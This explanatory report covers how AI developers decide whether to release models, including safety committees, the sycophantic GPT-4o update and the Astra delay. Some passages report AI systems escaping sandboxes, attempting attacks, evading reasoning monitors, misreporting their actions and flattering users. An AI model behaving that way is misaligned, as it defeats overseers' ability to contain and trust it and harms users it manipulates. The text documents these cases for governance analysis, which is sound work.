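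The committee gained a more specific power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its for-profit business. OpenAI agreed that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the release was allowed under the company's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the for-profit company after the restructuring, but the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not.

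Directors also have different roles in changing the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does with the SAG's other recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore approve a change to an inconvenient rule unless the board steps in.

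The companies also treat marginal risk differently. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. It does not need its board's approval. Anthropic relies on rules about who must approve a marginal-risk argument, while OpenAI relies on public disclosure and a minimum level of protection. A company could reasonably adopt both approaches.

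### Who runs OpenAI's tests?

The SAG's work depends on the staff who test the models, and in 2026 OpenAI reorganised them. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that it still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

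The dispute is partly about what counts as a team. In both accounts, senior specialists are in charge of separate risks. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now "holds the whole picture", which would be a serious loss if a model combined moderate abilities in several fields. OpenAI's reply weakens that argument, since Jain at least receives reports on all three risks, but it leaves open whether anyone below her has the time and the duty to consider them together.

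### What the compliance framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The document's section on responsibility assigns compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European Union's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for European purposes. The section refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides about deployments.

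A regulator can therefore tell which legal entity to pursue, but it has to consult the voluntary document to find out who decides. Under the compliance framework, a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not name the person who approves it. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This written justification draws on the SAG's recommendations and, where available, advice from outside experts.

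The compliance framework has a more elaborate revision procedure. The SAG, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other executives can propose changes. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors for oversight, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework requires none of this for changes to the thresholds that OpenAI applies voluntarily.

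### Reviews at each stage of a model's life

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

During research, OpenAI keeps a new model in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before then, staff test the model's alignment and how easily a monitoring system can detect its bad behaviour. In one test, they replay records from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would have acted. They also install the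 same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that protect the public version.

Before release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and examines any warnings from its monitors during internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Internal use therefore provides evidence for the release decision, but only because staff have already accepted some of the risk.

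These reviews fill a gap in the 2025 framework, which applied to purely internal systems mainly when they were agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. 日本時事新聞 reports that the SAG may check the decisions at each stage and that the board's committee oversees them. A model must pass a review, but the SAG does not necessarily take part in it and has no veto. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree about publication, the SAG makes the final decision.

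In September OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. This requirement would be stronger if OpenAI named someone who could reject the documentation.

OpenAI has already given people well below the chief executive authority to act in an emergency during training. Under the rules it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary immediately alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At release, by contrast, leadership can proceed without waiting for the SAG to resolve its doubts.

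An incident on 20 September suggests that this authority does not guarantee a fast response. A model in training contacted an outside chatbot through a flaw in its isolated environment. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to give that order promptly.

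### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has spread responsibility across several committees. Its February 2025 framework required staff to write a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, and required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the plan. It named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as examples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

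A council that includes scientists and people from outside the product teams can challenge a launch more easily than one employee can. But the framework allowed one or more councils to approve a plan and did not rank them. If the AGI Safety Council objected to a plan that another council approved, an outsider could not tell from the text which would prevail. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had the same difficulty in 2026.

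Google DeepMind added explicit decisions on acceptable risk in September 2025. It also extended its reviews of safety arguments to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research, which gives it a formal check on some internal deployments. Anthropic's written policy lacks such a check, though Anthropic is clearer about who signs off.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

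The other large developers published shorter accounts in 2025. Under Meta's February framework, research and product teams assessed a model, with help from reviewers in other disciplines where necessary, before "senior-level decision-makers", whose job titles it did not give, chose what to do. xAI's August framework assigned an owner to each major risk, which tells employees whom to contact, but an owner responsible for reducing a risk may not have the authority to stop a launch because of it.

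Microsoft's February 2025 framework describes the decision more exactly. Staff send an assessment of the model before and after safeguards, with a recommendation, to the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme. Staff must also argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates then decide. The framework is also subject to Microsoft's usual internal audit and board oversight.

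When a model crosses a critical threshold under Amazon's framework from the same month, the testing team reports it to the senior vice-president of the group that developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership reviews the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The security officer and the lawyers may have a different view from the developers, but the framework gives neither a separate veto.

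The table compares the procedures for an ordinary release. For Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, it uses the 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who assesses the model | Who decides | Who could block or reverse the decision | Does the decider answer for revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, with comments from other staff | The chief executive and the RSO | Either of the two; the board through its general powers | The chief executive does; the RSO does not directly |
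| OpenAI | Safety researchers, then the SAG | The chief executive or a delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who run the evaluations | One or more councils | Possibly another council | Partly, since senior executives lead some councils |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Nobody specified | Probably |
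| xAI | Staff, with an owner for each risk | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Staff who evaluate the model and its safeguards | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The board, through its general oversight | Less directly than a product head |
| Amazon | The team that runs the threshold tests | Senior leadership | Nobody specified | Yes |

### The three lines model

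Banks and other large companies face a similar problem when the people who profit from a risk also help to measure it. Many use the "three lines" model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the staff who take risks in their work, such as a bank's lenders. The second is specialists who set limits, monitor the lenders and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board independently of management.

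In an AI company, the research and product teams would be the first line, and safety officers and review committees the second. An internal auditor might pick ten past launches and check whether the committee received the complete test results, whether an executive overruled it, and whether the promised safeguards were running on launch day. The auditor could find that a required report was missing without being an expert on biological weapons.

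OpenAI has a recognisable second line in the SAG, but leadership controls its membership. Risk-taking and oversight also overlap lower down, because the Preparedness team both measured dangers and designed the remedies. People who build a safeguard know it well but may be slow to see its failures. For the third line, the compliance framework mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, which are normally second-line work. The Preparedness Framework calls for outside security audits but does not provide for an auditor to check how leadership treated the SAG's recommendations.

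At Anthropic, the RSO is part of the second line when overseeing the policy, but not when approving a release with the chief executive. An officer who shared in that decision is poorly placed to challenge it afterwards. Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to having a third line. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the main procedures. The policy does not require the internal reviewers to report to the board.

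Microsoft fits the model best on paper, because it explicitly subjects its framework to independent internal audit. That is probably more because of its long history as a listed company than because of special caution about AI. The audit still gives someone outside the decision-making chain a routine reason to inspect the records.

International banking standards also include protections for the second line. The Basel Committee, which writes them, advises that a bank's board should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank should publicly disclose a removal. Anthropic's policy doesn't give the RSO this protection, nor does OpenAI's framework give it to the SAG's members.

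The three-lines model makes a risk rating harder to ignore but does little to make it accurate. Many banks had risk departments and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis and took ruinous risks anyway. An auditor can confirm that the right people read a report without knowing whether its conclusion was correct. Anthropic's annual outside check has this limitation by design, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

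### Is a rating only advice?

A critic could argue that these procedures matter little if the chief executive can overrule the safety staff. On that view, a High rating is only advice. The executive also answers to investors and customers, and the staff, knowing this, may soften their conclusions to remain influential. In OpenAI's framework, the rule against filibustering and leadership's control of appointments support this argument.

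Supporters of the present arrangement reply that someone accountable has to make the decision. Safety specialists can estimate the chance that a model will help an attacker, but a release also affects the defenders who would use it and the company's ability to pay for further safety work. A committee with an absolute veto might refuse every difficult case, since it would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. A veto could also distort the rating, because if a High rating automatically stopped a launch, executives would have a strong reason to press the assessors for a lower one or to appoint more agreeable assessors.

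The reply makes a good case for giving one person the final decision, but a weaker one for letting that person overrule others unobserved. Accountability depends on somebody else learning what the executive did and being able to respond. Anthropic partly meets this condition by sending staff comments to the board and the trust after each report. OpenAI's directors have an express power to reverse a decision, but no rule guarantees that they hear of a disagreement in time.

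A company can also separate the rating from the decision to accept the risk. Safety staff would decide whether a model was High, and the chief executive would have to sign off on any release despite that rating. The executive would keep the authority that the defenders consider necessary, but could no longer describe the model as safer than the safety staff had found it. OpenAI's procedure is already close to this, since the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI would need to bar leadership from changing that finding and require leadership to send its reasons to the board before releasing a model against the SAG's advice.

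## Who decides about risks the frameworks leave out?

Safety committees and responsible officers rate models only for the few catastrophic harms their frameworks list. A chatbot can encourage a lonely user to depend on it, flirt with a child, or advise someone to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover none of these harms. Staff deal with them in ordinary product review, before releasing a new feature or updated model. Companies publish little about these reviews, so much of what outsiders know comes from mistakes, leaks and lawsuits.

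Harms outside the frameworks could be as large in total as the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI counts as severe. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a change in the chatbot's manner led to grave injury for one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people would be harmed, but the change would not raise the model's risk level.

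### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had approved the update.

The problem began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

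Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but most of them concerned malicious users. OpenAI also checked the model's answers about suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and for hallucination (stating invented facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them.

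OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the launch process had no test for it and did not yet include research on emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model, so the testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding the update back. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote that "we" made the decision, without naming a person or committee.

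The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just used the same kind of rating to train the model. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on such a test. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of that training signal.

The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem at the time, and a company that stopped every launch because someone disliked the model's tone would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while staff worked out what was bothering the testers.

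By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Being able to reverse a release this quickly is a reason to review everyday products less strictly than dangerous abilities, since a company cannot recall instructions for a weapon once the model has given them out. The argument is weaker when users acted on the chatbot's encouragement before the rollback began.

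### What can now block a launch at OpenAI?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons it might block a release, even if they couldn't be measured perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

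These promises go further than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because they cover updates that add no dangerous ability. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it publishes safety tests in system cards only for big launches. It later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

In other respects the promises are much looser than the framework, which has written levels and named decision-makers. They set no limit on flattery or false information above which a launch must stop. They do not name the person who approves the model's behaviour or require that person to record a disagreement with the testers. If the same dispute arose again, the testers would have a stronger case than they had in April 2025, but the decision-maker could still judge the fault too minor to block the launch.

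OpenAI could write a more exact rule without first settling how much flattery is acceptable. For example, staff could prepare 500 conversations in which a user proposes something unwise, such as giving up a prescribed medicine, and count how often the model encourages the idea. The rule would block any update that encouraged such ideas more often than the current version. Staff would still have to choose representative conversations and decide how large a difference mattered, but they would do so before seeing the new model's results.

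Such tests are easier to run than tests for catastrophic risks, because a company can check directly what its chatbot tells a simulated user who is thinking about suicide. The difficulty of measurement is therefore a weaker excuse for vague criteria on bad advice. Emotional dependence is harder to test for, because it may take months to develop and each of the model's answers may look harmless on its own.

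### Meta's written standards for chatbots

Meta had much more detailed rules, but some of them permitted harm they should have prevented. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined which answers employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist, according to the Reuters article, which Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

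One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed it to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards prohibited hate speech, with an exception that let a chatbot argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. They also barred definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend", but let a chatbot write false content if it acknowledged the content was untrue.

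According to the document, these answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A company does need to tell its contractors which answers are merely poor and which they must reject. But contractors working from this document would have had no reason to reject a romantic conversation with a child.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised content about children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also conceded that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta therefore had two contradictory written rules, and the staff who trained the chatbots used the more permissive one.

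The failure Reuters described was in the approval itself. Meta had involved more than product managers, but the three departments and the ethicist who signed off on the standards still approved an indefensible rule. Reuters did not report that executives had overruled any test result or internal objection. The departments may have assumed that someone else had checked the difficult passages, or they may have read them and agreed. Stone's explanation that the passages were errors does not show which happened.

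Meta removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey's office cited the timing as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, including some that it declined to comment on, and it would not provide the updated document. Outsiders therefore knew that Meta had withdrawn the worst rules, but not what had replaced them. Meta and OpenAI both added rules for teenagers' use of chatbots after that summer's criticism, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

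Meta would do fairly well on one test of whether a company's criteria bind it, because it wrote them down before its chatbots answered anyone. But the written criteria made the mistake worse, since detailed instructions can lead a large workforce to apply the same bad judgement consistently. Publishing the criteria would probably have helped more than adding detail. A parent or journalist could have recognised the problem without technical training, whereas few outsiders can tell whether a biological threshold is too high.

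### Meta's automated risk reviews

A few months earlier, Meta had begun shifting product reviews from people to AI. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. These assessments covered changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and checked, for example, whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before a team could release it to billions of users.

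Under the new procedure, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The system lists the risks and what the team must do about them, and the team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. According to NPR, the product team decides whether to have a manual review.

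Suppose a team wants a chatbot to remember what teenagers have told it about their friends. If the team describes this as a feature for "more personal conversations", the AI system may miss a danger that a human reviewer would have asked about. The team also checks its own compliance with whatever the system requires. Even an honest team could describe the feature incompletely and misjudge its own compliance, because it knows the feature well and has thought mostly about its benefits.

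Meta also evaluates its product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and had little incentive to prioritize privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more risk.

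Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that technology made low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable, but did not confirm or deny the details in NPR's report. But according to the internal documents, Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

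There is a reasonable case for automating some of this work, because reviewers who spend less time on minor changes, such as button colours, have more time for products such as a chatbot aimed at teenagers. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated work, though people would still need to check them. The benefit depends on sorting projects correctly. If a product team can classify its own project as routine, the people who gain most from a quick launch decide whether it gets an independent review. Audits may find a misclassified project, but only after users have the feature.

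NPR's documents describe a general change. They do not identify a launch at which the AI system overrode a human warning, or connect the change to the chatbot standards. The plan changed the reviewer's independence, but unevenly across regions. Meta said internally that its European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union, so the same feature could be reviewed differently depending on where its users lived.

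### What the states allege about OpenAI's launches

State governments are now asking courts to examine launch decisions that so far only the companies have described. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

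The states allege that OpenAI had reason to know of the dangers from whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs, but rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested.

The states treat sycophancy as part of a deliberate effort to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI says the flattery in April 2025 was unintended and came from a combination of training changes. Even if that is true, OpenAI could still face a difficult question in court, because it used people's approval to train the model and then gave that approval decisive weight in the launch.

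Florida had made more specific allegations in June. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of the original GPT-4o and that the safety testing was flawed. The article also quotes an email to OpenAI's board in which Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, complained that the company put product and revenue first, AI capabilities and research second, and safety third. The email is evidence of a senior employee's view at the time, but it does not establish what testers found in any particular model.

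*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before that launch, though the states doubt that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

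The suits could make internal launch records public even if the states lose. They could also change how OpenAI makes these decisions. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas, which filed its own suit on 23 October, wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Texas also wants OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT and pay up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive trade practices law. OpenAI said it was willing to work with Texas and other states, but on industry-wide policies.

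An outside expert with that power would have more authority over everyday harms than the Safety Advisory Group has over catastrophic ones, because OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group. The expert would still need a standard for how much bad advice or flattery is too much. Without one, the court would be moving the discretion from OpenAI to the expert, though the expert, unlike OpenAI, would have no product to sell.

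## Have risk levels delayed, limited or stopped a release?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models that they could have sold. OpenAI cited a risk level when it delayed and restricted the release of a model called Astra. For the other decisions, the companies either gave reasons that their written thresholds do not cover or cited no rule. A delay may protect people whatever the reason for it, but if it depends on the judgement of a few executives, outsiders have little basis for predicting whether the company would do the same again.

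### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, was not involved. In early August, OpenAI's staff received new test results for Astra, and on the evening of 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model can attack many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

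OpenAI paused internal work with Astra unless it already met new, stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the networks and tools the model could reach, and better protection for its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI had previously required monitors for its strongest models during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. From 7 August, it required them whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, for any purpose.

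On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. It described the cost and delay to its research as great, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

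OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the new safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

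### Which of these steps did the framework require?

If a model reached the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level, and not to release the model until the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to a pause once a model reached the threshold.

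The speed of OpenAI's response complicates this account. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and a company looking for a way around its rule could have kept training while it ran more tests. OpenAI instead applied stricter controls within a day, which is the best evidence that the framework changed what it did.

But OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It restarted the large run four days before it announced the Critical rating, and in the announcement it also specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. Because OpenAI published the rating and the standard together, the framework's strictest consequence, a full halt to development, never had to take effect.

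The rating also doesn't fully explain the two-week training pause. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure, and the pause covered other models as well as Astra. In August, however, it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both the incident and the test results probably contributed, and OpenAI would have had good reason to stop some training even without a framework.

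Some steps were clearly voluntary. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments, so it went beyond that commitment when it publicly warned about an unfinished model.

### A Critical model can still go on sale

OpenAI's top rating requires safeguards but does not forbid release. Once Astra had the rating, the company's leadership had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published some of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers may stop attempts that the model does not refuse.

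The company also tested how the models behaved without a malicious user. It gave them very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports one unfavourable result, which is that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and Astra's reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. This is a reasonable argument, but the monitors are one of the safeguards that justified releasing a Critical model.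 A rule against releasing any model that is harder to monitor than its predecessor would have blocked Astra's release. The framework instead let leadership weigh this result against the favourable ones.

The 1 September announcement did not include a minimum refusal rate for the launch. Outsiders can see that Astra's protections were better than Sol's, but without a stated minimum they cannot tell whether 91.5 per cent was enough for a more dangerous model.

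OpenAI justifies releasing Critical models by arguing that defenders should find flaws in their systems before attackers do. A ban on release would have denied defenders the model, and it would probably have made the rating harder to give. Astra's test results did not match the Critical criterion word for word, but OpenAI still chose the higher level. It could err on the side of caution because the rating did not prevent it from selling the model.

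### The biology ratings of 2025

Both companies had already raised their protections before they were sure that a model needed them. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it used for the first time. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution.

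In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High level for biology, and the company described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. The next month it gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

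Neither company announced that the decision had delayed a product, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* calls the biology measures a precedent for "the framework biting". The measures changed what the companies sold, because the models came with filters and security that their earlier models had lacked. In each case the written threshold gave staff a reason to act on uncertain evidence. Waiting for proof would have meant adding the protections after customers were already using the models.

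### Anthropic withholds Mythos

No risk-level threshold triggered Anthropic's longest known delay of a finished model. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Only a handful of organisations could use it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar ability with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological work.

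The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos came from outside its system of risk levels. The delay still lasted about two months, compared with less than four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and that model's release. A company can evidently give up sales for safety even when no rule requires it.

A rule would have added a published condition for ending the delay. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in less than three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The new safeguards may well have justified that change, but Anthropic's policy contained no standard for cyber safeguards that outsiders could compare them with. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that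 the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release. The US government apparently wanted even more caution, since it restricted Fable within days.

### OpenAI cancels a model and pauses training again

OpenAI also stopped work for reasons that its risk levels do not cover. In July 2026, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model built to work on a problem for a long time without supervision. OpenAI paused staff access to the model after they saw kinds of failure that the tests before internal deployment had missed, and it used those failures to design new tests. A release rule could not have caught this problem, because it appeared during internal use.

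In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was not reliable enough to release safely. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that she said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had and had not taken. She also said it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

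OpenAI turned to improving the safety of future models instead of fixing this one for a later launch. This is the only case here in which a company is known to have completely abandoned a planned release.

The Preparedness Framework has no risk level for dishonesty, but the cancellation fits the looser promise about deception and reliability that OpenAI made after the 2025 GPT-4o update. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests a simple rule that the promise lacked, which is to release no model that scores worse on an important safety test than the one it replaces. OpenAI does not apply such a rule consistently, since three weeks earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than Sol.

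When the Journal published its report, OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. That pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI, and began after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. It covered more than the August pause, which applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and testing, and how the company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in them.

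OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts covered the start of this pause, but it applied to only one activity and did not specify when training could resume. On 28 September, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI was still writing its framework for the safety documentation it wanted from developers before they continued such runs.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

In August Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had made three decisions, each with a different scope, though some headlines described a single six-week delay to a release.

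Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the classifiers that block misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause is to last until the classifiers improve, and Amodei gave no date in that passage. Customers can still use models already released.

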